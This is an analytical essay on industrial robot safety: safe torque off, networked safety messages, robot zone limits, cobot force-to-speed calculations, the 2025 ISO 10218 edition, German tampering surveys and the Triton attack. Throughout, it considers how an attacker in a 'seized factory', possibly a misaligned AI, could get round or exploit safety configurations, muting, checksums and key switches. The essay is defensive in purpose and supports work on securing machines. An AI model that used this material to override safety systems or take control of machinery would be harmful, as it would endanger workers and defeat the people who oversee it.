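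A single short-circuited transistor is less dangerous in a motor drive than in a simple on-off switch, because the steady current it may let through does not make the motor's field rotate. In the worst case, two transistors that fail at the same moment can jerk a permanent-magnet motor through part of a turn.

In a category 1 stop, the drive slows the motor and then enters this torque-free state, according to Control Design's guide to emergency stops. Rockwell, which sells such drives, lists further advantages, including a smaller cabinet, longer drive life and less downtime. A Siemens employee in the Eng-Tips thread wrote that the function makes the upstream contactor unnecessary. Another contributor did not trust the parts built into drives and preferred to open a contactor between the drive and the motor.

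Safe torque off does not hold the arm up, so the brakes still have to close. It also does not make the drive safe to touch, because mains voltage is still present.

Whether an attacker could override safe torque off depends on how the signal reaches the drive. If two wires run from a safety relay to terminals on the drive, and the circuit that blocks the pulses is separate from the drive's processor, no network command can restore the pulses. This gives nearly the same protection as a contactor. In many newer drives, the signal arrives as a message from the safety controller and is read by software in the drive, so the emergency stop button may be the only part of the chain that works without software.

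### Stopping one zone and muting a light curtain

Mosher describes hardwired safety as a separate system added on top of the controls, whose only purpose is to shut down a machine that is otherwise working well. Duplicating every relay and contactor for each device was expensive, so builders often wired one stop to cut the power to many devices. If somebody interrupted a light curtain on an assembly machine at the wrong moment, the whole machine halted. Workers then had to return the tools to their starting positions, throw away spoiled parts and find the right step in the sequence.

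With a safety controller, the program can cut power to only the devices that could hurt the person at the light curtain. In a line of ten welding cells, opening the gate of cell four might stop that robot and the conveyor beside it, while the other nine robots keep working until they run out of parts. Christopher also lists the advantage of orderly shutdowns, from which a machine can recover without a technician.

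In a seized factory, both features would favour the attacker even without tampering, because each stop halts less of the plant and recovery needs fewer willing people. The zones are also set in the safety configuration. An electrician can trace the cable from a red button on a hardwired machine to the contactors it controls, but on a programmed machine, whoever can change the program can change what the button stops without changing how it looks or feels.

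Muting goes further and suspends a safeguard on purpose. For example, a robot may stack boxes on pallets, which leave the cell when full on a conveyor through an opening with a light curtain. Every pallet would interrupt the beams and stop the robot, so the designer places extra sensors around the opening. When a pallet triggers them in the expected order and within the expected time, the safety controller ignores the curtain until the pallet has passed. A person walking through should not produce the same pattern. A time limit ends the muting if a pallet gets stuck, and a lamp often shows that the curtain is inactive.

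Relays can also mute a light curtain, but a program makes it easier to adjust the muting sequence and timing for new products. The safeguard then depends on those settings. If they are too permissive, by carelessness or intent, a person may walk in behind a pallet while the curtain is inactive, even though the curtain itself is working properly. Muting also lets material flow in and out of a cell for hours without anyone pressing reset, which is useful on a night shift without workers and would be useful to an attacker for the same reason.

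### Safety messages on an ordinary network

Early safety networks often had their own cables. Joe Lazzara, who ran the sensor maker Scientific Technologies, told Christopher that the newest networks combined safety and control in one unit and needed no separate safety network or even a separate safety controller. The red button on a conveyor might then connect to a small input module nearby, which sends the button's state over the same cable that carries the robot's program numbers and the production counts.

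The association behind the PROFIBUS industrial network introduced PROFIsafe, a widely used set of rules for such messages, at the end of the 1990s. Its designers assumed that any cable, switch or network chip might lose a message, repeat it, delay it, deliver it to the wrong device or garble its contents. They left the network as it was and put all the checks in the safety devices at either end, a principle engineers call the black channel.

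Each message carries the safety data, for example that the button is not pressed, and a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message. The sender and receiver also keep a running count, which reveals lost and repeated messages, and an agreed address reveals messages from the wrong device. A timer in the receiver restarts with every valid message. If a check fails or the timer runs out, the receiver brings its part of the machine to the safe state. A cut network cable therefore stops the machine, as a cut wire does in a relay circuit.

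If the receiver's timer allows up to 150 milliseconds for a message to arrive, the designer has to add that time to the stopping time. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the light curtain must then stand 0.24 metres further from the robot.

The checksum is very good at catching accidental errors. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a message that interference has scrambled at random will match its checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases. But the rules for computing it are public and involve no secret key, so an attacker can give a false message a matching checksum every time. The original PROFIsafe checks therefore offer little protection against forgery, and plants have to keep intruders off the network by other means. An attacker who merely disturbs the traffic stops the robots, which could help a saboteur but not someone who wants the robots to work.

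### What the grades leave out

SIL and PL measure how well a safety function withstands random faults and how carefully its makers avoided mistakes, but not how well it resists someone who deliberately changes the program. In Sammarco's comparison, the analysis covered the system's structure, hardware failure rates, test intervals, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and human error. None of these would change if an outsider could rewrite the safety program over the network.

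The defences against random failure do not help much either. If someone loads an altered program into a safety controller, both processors run it and get the same results. The self-tests also pass, because the memory and outputs still work.

Deliberate changes, unlike random faults, can also be repeated across many cells at once. If a factory has 100 cells whose gate functions each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the boundary between PL d and PL e, it can expect one such failure in about eleven years, and two in the same week would be very unlikely. An attacker who has found a way to alter one safety program could use it on every cell with the same controller on the same day.

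A system's safety grade does not show whether it has a program to alter. The Siemens manual contains circuits for emergency stops, gates and light curtains that reach SIL 3 or PL e with a safety relay, and others that reach the same grades with a modular system that engineers configure by software. *When less is more*, in Processing Magazine, describes a refinery shutdown system built from relays and similar parts that also has a SIL 3 certificate and needs no network. The article favours such hardware, but the certificate supports its point. Someone judging a seized factory would need the circuit diagrams, because the grades on the certificates would look alike.

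Some engineers soon recognized that programmable safety controllers were easier to alter than relays. Tom Tomack, who led electrical engineering at the packaging machine builder Klockner Bartelt, told Control Design in 2003 that the company tended to stay with isolated relays, partly because there was "no external means of changing it". A PLC was easier to modify, Tomack said, which made unauthorized modification more likely. Forman, at DaimlerChrysler, advised builders to use special passwords and take further precautions. The likelier culprit at the time was an employee who wanted to get rid of an annoying stop, and neither Tomack nor Forman was talking about a hostile state or a misaligned AI.

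The life cycle does make an attack somewhat harder. The standard requires engineers to document and test each change to the safety program, which is usually separate from the control program. An attacker who controls the robot programs, the PLC and the screens therefore does not automatically control the safety program. The protection this separation gives depends on the passwords, keys and network boundaries around the safety configuration, which SIL and PL do not grade. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if the hazard analysis finds malicious or unauthorised action reasonably foreseeable, but refers to other standards for the methods.

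NFPA 79 took longer. Its 2024 edition, 22 years after the standard first allowed software in category 0 emergency stops, contains a cybersecurity clause, 4.10. According to the committee's text in NFPA (2023), a machine connected to a network "shall be permitted to comply" with it. Compliance requires a vulnerability assessment, a certificate that the system's design resists known attacks, and documents for the people who inspect, operate and maintain it. As Intertek's *Cybersecurity Takes Center Stage* (2025) explains, the word "permitted" makes compliance optional unless a customer, an authority or another rule demands it. Intertek lists overridden emergency stops among the possible results of an attack. It sells cybersecurity assessments and describes no case, but the warning is plausible for any machine whose emergency stop passes through a program.

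The committee's first draft of the next edition, in NFPA (2025), leaves clause 4.10 unchanged but updates the reference to ISO 13849-1 to the 2023 edition. The draft also lists program storage, inputs, displays and safety interlocks among the circuits that may stay live when someone turns off the machine's main switch, as long as there is a warning sign. On such a machine, the main switch cuts power to the motors but may leave parts of the control system running.

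## Limits on speed, position and force move inside the robot, 2005 to 2025

The safety controller in the seat-frame cell can cut the arm's motor power, but it has no information about where the arm is or how fast it is moving. Installers who wanted to keep an arm out of part of its reach therefore used hardware, such as steel end stops or cams that operated a switch when a joint turned too far. The robot controller had this information, because the encoder on each motor reports the joint's angle many times a second. But a single processor that miscalculated the arm's position would probably also fail to notice that the arm was in the wrong place. In the 2000s robot makers dealt with this by running the calculation twice, much as the makers of safety controllers had.

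### Dual Check Safety

The Japanese robot maker FANUC calls its version Dual Check Safety. *Detailed Introduction to Dual Check Safety (DCS) in Robotic Work Cells* (Futrell, 2024) describes two processors in the robot controller that read position and speed data from the motors, compare them with stored limits and cross-check the result. If the arm exceeds a limit, the controller cuts motor power through two separate channels.

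FANUC Robotics America's brochure *R-30iA Dual Check Safety (DCS) Position and Speed Check* (2009) lists four kinds of limit. Two restrict how far and how fast a single joint may turn. For the other two, the controller calculates the tool's position from the joint angles, then checks that the tool stays inside or outside a set zone and below a set speed. An engineer can define a zone as a box, by recording two opposite corners, or as a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. The engineer also covers the arm and its tool with simple shapes such as spheres and boxes, and the controller checks whether these shapes stay within the zone.

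FANUC advertised the option as "eliminating the need for external dynamic axis limiting devices". A dynamic limit changes while the robot works. Suppose the seat-frame cell had two fixed welding tables instead of a turntable, and a worker loaded one while the robot welded at the other. Without the option, cams and switches on the robot's base joint would mark off the two halves of its swing, and a relay circuit would control which half the arm could enter. With Dual Check Safety, a pressure-sensitive mat detects the worker and activates a zone that keeps the arm away from the worker's table. FANUC also said that such a cell no longer needed an external safety controller and took up less floor space. An arm with a 2-metre reach can sweep a circle of 12.6 square metres. Confining it to the front half saves about half of that area if the fence would otherwise have to enclose the arm's full reach.

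The limit, once set by a cam that a fitter moved with a spanner, became a number in the robot controller. Other manufacturers made the same change. The Japanese company Yaskawa documents limits on the range and speed of both the individual joints and the whole arm of its Motoman robots. Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* covers safety-limited speed and position alongside safe torque off. FANUC still promotes Dual Check Safety as needing no external sensors or added hardware.

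Unlike a steel block, which physically holds the arm back, a zone only triggers a stop once the arm has crossed the line. According to Futrell, a fast arm may come to rest several centimetres outside the zone, so the designer has to leave room for this overshoot.

A separate passcode protects the settings. The controller also computes a signature, a number that changes when the settings do, and records the date and time with it. It can also switch on a warning light after a change. The signature helps detect tampering only if somebody compares it with the one on record. Engineers also have ordinary reasons to change a zone. Futrell, for example, suggests redefining a zone that keeps the robot from finishing its job.

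An attacker who can rewrite the robot program but not these settings cannot make the arm reach a conveyor outside its zone or exceed its speed limit. Any attempt cuts the motor power, and in Futrell's recovery procedure someone resets the alarm and steers the arm back into the zone by hand. Within those limits, though, the attacker can order any movement. The checks don't cover what the arm carries or what its tool does to the workpiece, so they would not prevent a welding robot from ruining every frame or joining other parts that arrive in the fixture. The controller also checks the shapes an engineer entered, not the tool itself, so a longer tool could stick out of the zone without triggering a stop.

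### Manual mode and the enabling switch

Position and speed checks can run in an empty building, but manual mode works only with a technician present. The robot safety standard specifies an automatic mode and two manual modes, one at reduced speed and one at high speed. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the American National Standards Institute's summary of the standard, the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key.

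In reduced-speed mode, a technician can stand next to the arm, and the tool may move no faster than 250 millimetres a second. If the technician takes half a second to react to a wrong movement, the tool travels 12.5 centimetres in that time, compared with a metre at a production speed of 2 metres a second. FANUC's *Safety functions for robots* describes a Dual Check Safety function that monitors this limit whenever the robot is in manual mode.

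The technician also has to keep the enabling switch half pressed. On a standard three-position switch, squeezing all the way stops the arm, and easing back to the middle does not restart it. The technician has to let go completely and press again, so the arm stays still if they squeeze in fright and then relax their grip.

High-speed manual mode lets a technician watch a new program at working speed from close by. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. It reports that the 2025 edition makes this mode optional, allows it only for checking programs, and requires the three-position enabling switch.

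An attacker with nobody on the floor can do almost nothing with a robot in manual mode, because someone must hold the switch for every movement. An employee who turns the key to manual and removes it could therefore prevent the arm from running a program by itself, provided the selector acts on the safety system and not only on the control program. However, the standard also lets manufacturers replace the key with access codes, and the mode may then depend on software alone.

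A technician already inside the cell has less protection, because the enabling switch allows the arm to move but does not determine how it moves. An attacker who controls the robot controller could move the arm in a direction the technician did not ask for, at up to 250 millimetres a second, until the technician lets go of the switch.

### Four ways to work near people

Cobots work near people during production, with no one holding a switch. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 named four ways for robots to work near people but gave few details. ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016) supplied more detail, but it is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full standard.

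In a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm stands still while a person is in the shared space. The motors stay powered, but the safety system cuts the power if the arm moves. Once the person has left, the robot can resume without a manual reset. In hand guiding, a person steers the arm with a handle, for example to hold a dashboard in place while bolting it to a car.

In speed and separation monitoring, scanners or cameras track the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before the two can meet. The calculation of the minimum distance resembles the one for a light curtain, but it also counts the arm's movement toward the person. For example, an arm might move at 1 metre a second and take 0.4 seconds to stop after the system's 0.1-second response. At the walking speed usually assumed, a person covers 0.8 metres in that half second. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake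 and about 0.2 metres while braking. The two must therefore be at least 1.1 metres apart, plus allowances for an outstretched arm and for measurement errors. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes in half the time, 0.58 metres plus the same allowances is enough.

Most cobots rely on power and force limiting, which permits contact. Falco, Marvel and Norcross, who worked on test methods for cobots at the US standards institute NIST, describe it as a function that triggers a protective stop if the force or pressure of a contact exceeds a limit.

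In an empty building, a monitored stop and separation monitoring do not restrict the arm, so an attacker could run it at full speed all night. Hand guiding requires a person to lead the arm through every movement, so an arm that can only work this way is of little use to an attacker. Power and force limiting can stay active at all times, but an engineer may have set the robot to speed up when a scanner detects nobody nearby.

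### How a pain limit becomes a speed limit

The limits for power and force limiting come from experiments on people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a test device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The specification, ISO/TS 15066, also draws on earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers' research institute, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. It doubles the limits for a bump that lasts less than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

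A robot program specifies speeds, so engineers have to convert the force limits into speed limits. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion by modelling the robot as a block of mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a block of mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue as a spring of stiffness k between them.

When the blocks meet, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force is greatest when both move at the same speed, u. Total momentum does not change, so

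u = m_R × v / (m_R + m_H).

The two blocks now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference, which has gone into the spring, is

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) u² = ½ m v², where m = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Engineers call m the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores the energy F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

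v = F / √(m k).

If F is the largest force the body part should have to bear, v is the highest speed at which the robot may hit it.

Take a cobot whose moving parts weigh 16 kilograms and which carries a gripper and a part weighing 2 kilograms together. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the moving parts plus the load, which gives an effective mass of 10 kilograms. For the chest, the table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce from the specification gives a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kilograms, and

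v = 140 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.31 metres a second.

At that speed the chest compresses by 5.6 millimetres and absorbs about 0.4 joules. For a short bump the force limit is 280 newtons, so the permitted speed doubles to 0.63 metres a second.

The doubled limit does not apply if the arm can trap someone, for instance against a table. Zanella and colleagues argue that the usual formula is then too lenient even with the undoubled force, because a trapped body part cannot move away and the spring must absorb all the robot's energy. They would replace the reduced mass with the robot's whole effective mass. The table below applies both calculations to the same 10-kilogram effective mass, using the body values from Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi.

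| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit for a bump (m/s) | Speed limit if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Upper arm | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Thigh | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

A free hand is light enough for the arm to push aside, but where the arm could trap a hand, it has to move at about one-eighth of the speed allowed for a free one. A worker at a shared table is more likely to get a hand caught than any other body part.

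Few factories have sensors that can tell a hand from a face, so a cautious engineer has to set a robot's speed for the most dangerous contact possible. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 metres a second for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, if it might bump into someone's face, and 0.10 if it might trap someone. If it were certain that the arm could only bump into a chest, it could move at about 1.5 metres a second on average.

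The formula can be too strict. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares the formula's results with collisions measured on two cobots. In one case, a cobot whose pressure-sensitive cover triggered the emergency stop could move at 0.45 metres a second, where the specification prescribes 0.13. The formula can also be too lenient, because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and direction of movement. Zanella and colleagues note that the half-mass rule is usually cautious but underestimates the effective mass in some positions.

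Speed limits this low would hinder an attacker who needed output, because moving a part half a metre at 0.1 metres a second takes 5 seconds. They offer much less protection against heavier parts. If the same cobot picks up 5 kilograms instead of 2, its effective mass rises to 13 kilograms, but the permitted speed for slow contact with the chest falls only from 0.31 to 0.28 metres a second. The robot might not slow down even that much, because in most cells an engineer calculates the limit once and enters a fixed speed. The heavier part would then move slightly faster than permitted.

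### Sharp tools

A force limit offers little protection against a blade, because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 50 newtons spread over half a square centimetre produces 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the Mainz pain limits. The same force on a cutting edge 10 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

An American test method in the standards database StandICT.eu comes with a warning not to consider a power and force limited robot safe "out of the box", because the robot is only one component of an application.

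An attacker without helpers cannot fit a knife to a robot that has a plastic gripper. But many cells have an automatic tool changer, and robots that deburr or trim parts already hold sharp tools. The force and speed limits stay the same whichever tool the robot is holding, unless an engineer has programmed the safety configuration to switch limits with the tool.

### Settings and muscles

Software can remove a force limit if the limit is a setting, but not if it is a physical limit of the machine. A cobot that can lift 10 kilograms at full stretch must be able to push upwards with about 98 newtons at the tool, in addition to holding up its own arm. With the tool half as far from the shoulder, the same motor torque produces roughly 200 newtons, which is more than the slow-contact limit for the chest and three times the limit for the face. The motors are therefore strong enough to hurt someone,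 and the safety configuration prevents it. If someone changed that configuration, the cobot would be an ordinary light industrial robot working without a fence.

The earliest cobots, unlike later ones, had no motors to drive the load. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, engineers at Northwestern University in the United States, invented them in 1996. The worker pushed the load and the machine only steered it, so no program could have made the machine start moving on its own.

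Most modern cobots fall somewhere in between. No setting can raise the maximum load, speed or force of a light arm with small motors, but these maximums are often well above what a person can safely withstand. In a seized factory, the arm's physical limits would prevent heavy work such as pressing a bearing into a steel housing, which can take thousands of newtons. The safety settings would prevent much more, but only if no one changed them.

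### Robot classes in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition divides robots into two classes. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I robot must have moving parts that weigh at most 10 kilograms, a tool that can reach at most 250 millimetres a second, and a maximum force of 50 newtons. All other robots are Class II, including a stronger arm with a low force setting, because the limits apply to what the arm could do "without being limited by robot or safety functions".

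A Class I arm therefore carries little energy whatever its program does. Even if all 10 kilograms moved at full speed, the kinetic energy would be 0.3 joules, less than the chest absorbed in the example above. A force of 50 newtons is also below the pain limit for every part of the body that the Mainz researchers tested, as long as nothing sharp concentrates it.

The standard sets lower requirements for the electronics of such robots. Hartmann and colleagues give the minimum as PL b or SIL 1 for the safety functions of Class I robots, and PL d or SIL 2 for Class II. Ferraro and colleagues note that a manufacturer can reach PL b with a single channel and no monitoring. An attacker who changed the settings could therefore do the least with the robots that have the least reliable safety electronics.

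A Class I robot is practically impossible to retask for heavy or fast work, since its 50-newton force limit is only the weight of about 5 kilograms. It could still sort small parts, place components on a circuit board or apply glue, and an attacker might want it for such work. But few robots belong to this class. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* predicts that the vast majority will be Class II. That includes most cobots, because they can usually move at a metre a second or more.

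### More than twenty safety functions

Roberta Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the first part of the new edition, which covers the robot itself, up from just a few in 2011. She led the group that revised the standard and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots. She says the new edition mostly makes explicit what careful readers could already infer from the old one, but that every robot manufacturer still has gaps to close.

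IBF Solutions, a company that sells software and training for machine safety, gives some of the grades in the second part, which covers complete robot cells. The protective stop, the enabling switch and the reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second need PL d or SIL 2, but the emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1, which fits its role as a backup. IBF Solutions describes these grades as defaults that a designer may depart from after a more thorough risk assessment, while Hartmann and colleagues describe the list as binding.

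According to Hartmann and colleagues, two of the new functions in the 2025 edition limit the arm's stopping time and stopping distance. They address a weakness of older cells, in which a faster program or a heavier part can leave a light curtain too close to the arm. Such a function typically slows or stops the arm before its stopping distance can exceed a set limit. If an attacker loads a faster program, the light curtain is still far enough away, provided that nobody has changed the limit. The attacker could use any motion that stays within the limit.

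The new edition also defines a restart interlock, which enforces the manual reset, and a monitored standstill, which cuts the power if a stationary arm moves. It makes software limits on the robot's space, which the 2011 edition called "safety-rated soft axis and space limiting", full safety functions. Manufacturers must provide checksums for the settings so that an engineer can verify that the robot is running the approved version. The edition also has clauses on cybersecurity and remote control.

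For lifting, Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard now requires strength tests with a safety factor of 1.25 at rest and 1.1 in motion. An arm that passes has some reserve above its rated load, so an attacker could probably overload it a little, though this would shorten the life of the gearboxes.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

The second part of the standard absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. The formula for the separation distance is now binding. The pain limits are in an annex that is formally informative, though the main text refers to it. Zanella and colleagues found that ISO had carried the values over unchanged. An engineer who relies on power and force limiting now has to measure the forces and pressures in the finished application and assess contact with the head and face separately. According to Ferraro and colleagues, monitored standstill is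 no longer one of the ways of collaborating, which leaves hand guiding, separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

The standard has also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application consists of the robot, its tool, the workpiece and the task program. Nelson Shea adds that a "robot cell" in this sense does not need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

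Under this definition, an attacker who gives a cobot a different program or makes it pick up a different part has created a new application, and nobody has assessed its risks. The robot still enforces the speed, force and space limits that an engineer chose for the old application, which may be too loose for a sharp-edged part or a movement that could trap a hand against a table. In a cell without fences, the emergency stop would be the employees' only other protection from the arm.

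The new edition will reach factories slowly. The European Union listed it as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, so machines that comply with it can count as meeting the safety requirements it covers in EU law. Nelson Shea expects the 2011 edition to lapse in the spring of 2027. Most of the 5 million robots now at work were built before the new edition existed, and many of them have only the few safety functions that earlier editions required, plus any options the buyer paid for.

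## Tampering with safety systems and the rules that followed, 2006 to 2026

People who work at a machine have the most frequent reason to disable its safeguards. A technician trying to find out why tubes keep jamming in the seat-frame cell has to watch the clamps close, but opening the gate stops the cell. The technician would find the fault sooner if the cell ran with the gate open.

### Defeated safeguards in German factories

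In the early 2000s, Germany's statutory accident insurers kept coming across accidents on machines whose safeguards someone had bridged or removed. Their statistics had no code for tampering, so nobody knew how common it was. To find out, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues carried out two surveys, mainly in metalworking companies, and reported them in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("tampering with protective devices on machines", 2006).

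The first was a short questionnaire for the insurers' inspectors and for people attending training courses. Of the 940 who filled it in, about 65% were inspectors or safety specialists. Respondents estimated that just under 37% of safeguards were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an English summary by three members of the team, breaks this down into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily defeated. Safety specialists employed in the plants gave a lower total, just under a third. Respondents based all these figures on experience rather than counts.

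Respondents could give reasons in their own words. Faster work made up 22% of the answers, pressure of time or targets 14%, and higher output 7%.

For the second survey, inspectors recorded 202 cases of tampering that they noticed on routine visits or that employees pointed out. Most of the machines were machining centres, presses, milling machines and lathes, and 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old technology did not explain the tampering. Operators rated the danger of tampering lower than the inspectors did. On some machines, certain jobs were impossible without defeating a safeguard. According to a press statement on DGUV's website, some suppliers described how to tamper with their machines and provided the tools.

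Apfeld and colleagues caution that software tampering may be under-represented among the 202 cases, because an inspector can spot a missing switch more easily than a changed program.

The insurers' research institute ran another survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, who found the questionnaire at trade fairs, in journals or on social media.

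| | Survey of 2004 | Survey of 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 940 | 839 |
| Respondents estimated | share of safeguards defeated | share of machines with defeated safeguards |
| Temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Total | just under 37% | 27.2% |

The totals measure different things. If one safeguard in ten were defeated and every machine had four, about a third of the machines (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%) would have at least one defeated safeguard. The later survey also covered more industries. In wood and metal processing alone, respondents put the share at 39.6% of machines, so it is hard to say how much has improved. Most respondents (57.3%) thought tampering had declined over ten years, while 18.5% thought it had increased.

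People most often defeated movable guards, such as the gate of a robot cell. According to 45.4% of respondents, people defeat them frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for light barriers, pressure mats and similar devices, which get in the way less. This usually happened during fault clearing, setup and repairs. More than one respondent in five had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard, mostly during installation and test runs.

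Half the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew about the tampering. Where superiors tolerated it, 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by tampering, compared with 17.9%. Part of the difference may come from machines that are awkward to use, which give managers more reason to tolerate tampering. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks, reports that about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany are attributed to tampering.

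In a seized factory, an employee might try to stop a robot by opening the gate of its cell. If a colleague has disabled the gate switch, the arm keeps moving, and the employee learns of the bypass only then. The emergency stop button has its own contacts, so it may still work.

### Locking the safety configuration

A person has to be at the gate to defeat a gate switch, but a safety configuration can be changed remotely. Manufacturers and plant owners therefore use several safeguards to make the configuration harder to change.

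An engineer may need to move the boundary of the welding robot's zone by ten centimetres to make room for a new fixture. On a well-protected cell, the engineer connects a laptop to the safety controller, enters a password and turns a key on the controller from "run" to "program". The controller accepts a new configuration only with the key in that position. The engineer then compares the checksum on the controller's display with the one on the laptop, steers the arm to the new boundary to see whether it stops there, and signs a record of the change. Afterwards, the engineer turns the key back and takes it away.

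The password mainly keeps out employees who want to disable an annoying stop. It is weaker against an intruder who already controls the engineers' computers and may find it there. Manufacturers also have to plan for an owner who has lost the password and needs it in an emergency. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the American industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, notes that safety controllers generally had no better security than ordinary PLCs.

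The checksum helps only if somebody compares it with the one on record, and computing it requires no secret.

A digital signature adds the missing secret, a very long number called a private key that only the manufacturer holds. To sign a piece of software, the manufacturer condenses it into a short number and combines that number with the private key. The controller stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them. If anyone has changed even one bit of the software, the verification fails and the controller does not run it.

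Signing works well for the controller's built-in software, because one manufacturer writes it for every customer. The safety configuration is different in each plant, so the plant's own engineers have to sign it. If they keep their private key on a computer that an attacker controls, the attacker can sign a configuration too.

The key switch has to be turned by hand, but how much protection it offers depends on what it acts on. If it interrupts the circuit that writes to the controller's memory, no message can get around it. In other designs, the controller's software reads the switch's position and decides whether to accept changes, so the protection is only as good as that software.

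A separate network removes the route to the controller. Dragos describes several degrees of separation. A plant can put the safety controller and the computer that programs it behind a firewall that lets the rest of the plant read safety data but not change anything. Engineers then have to walk to that computer for each change, which Dragos considers acceptable because safety programs should change much less often than control programs. A completely separate network is more secure, but production loses sensor data it could use. Dragos says that in practice, convenience often leads to more connections than is ideal, sometimes more than the plant's operators know about.

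The test at the machine is the only step that checks what the arm does. An attacker with nobody on the floor cannot do this test, but that limits the attacker only if the controller refuses to run a new configuration until someone at the machine has confirmed it. If the sign-off is only a paper form, it keeps an honest engineer from forgetting the test but does not stop an intruder.

### Triton

In August 2017, a safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia detected an anomaly and shut the plant down. Investigators then found malware made for that type of controller. Most people now call the malware Triton, though the security firm Dragos named it Trisis.

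The controller was a Triconex, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Such controllers do for a chemical process what a gate switch or light curtain does for a robot cell. They work independently of the ordinary control system and shut the process down if, for example, a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. A Triconex has three processor modules that run the same program and vote on each result, and the controller takes a module out of service when its result differs from the other two. Like the paired processors in a machine's safety controller, this does not protect against a changed program, because all the modules run the same one.

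*What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (Chemical Processing, 2018), by two ARC Advisory Group consultants, concludes that the attackers shut the plant down by accident. If they had only wanted to halt it, they could have done so more easily through the ordinary control system. They were more likely trying to change the safety program so that it would not respond properly in a later emergency. The consultants thought a state was probably behind the attack, and in 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware.

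Dragos was more cautious about the danger. Nobody knew what the altered program would have done to the process, and a compromised safety controller can still protect people if it fails safe. This one did, but the owner was lucky that the attackers made a mistake.

Dragos also judged the attack hard to repeat elsewhere. Many plants use the same model of controller, but each plant's safety program is written for its own process, so attackers would need detailed knowledge of every new target. In December 2017 the company knew of only one victim, but it warned that others could now copy the general approach.

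This obstacle may be lower in a car plant, where dozens of welding cells can use the same safety program. But intruders who want the robots to keep working have less reason than saboteurs to change that program, because it already lets the robots run.

### The key in the program position

The Triconex controller had a physical key switch, and somebody had left it in the program position while the plant was running. Dragos states that the attackers could not have made arbitrary changes to the program if the switch had been in the run position, and the ARC consultants think the key alone would very likely have prevented the attack. If they are right, Triton is a strong argument for physical safeguards, because a switch would have stopped a state with a large budget and the patience to work for years.

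The event can also be read as evidence against relying on keys. Public accounts do not explain why the key was in that position, but convenience is the obvious guess. An engineer who expects to make another change tomorrow can save a walk by leaving the key turned. Nothing seems wrong, because the controller protects the plant equally well in either position. Like the gate switches in the German surveys, the key was inconvenient every time someone used it but rarely provided a benefit.

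Both readings are partly right, since the switch would probably have worked but the routine around it failed. An owner would benefit from knowing the position of every key on every controller at any given moment. If the share of controllers with keys left turned matched the share of German machines with permanently defeated safeguards, a factory with 100 safety controllers would have about ten open to changes on an average day. The comparison is loose, since a forgotten key annoys nobody and might go unnoticed for longer than a bypassed gate.

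The ARC consultants say the plant's operators should probably have had a warning on their screens. In a seized factory the attacker may control those screens, so a lamp wired directly to the key switch would be more reliable. Some switches release the key only in the run position, which makes a key left in the switch easier to notice, because it is missing from its hook in the supervisor's office.

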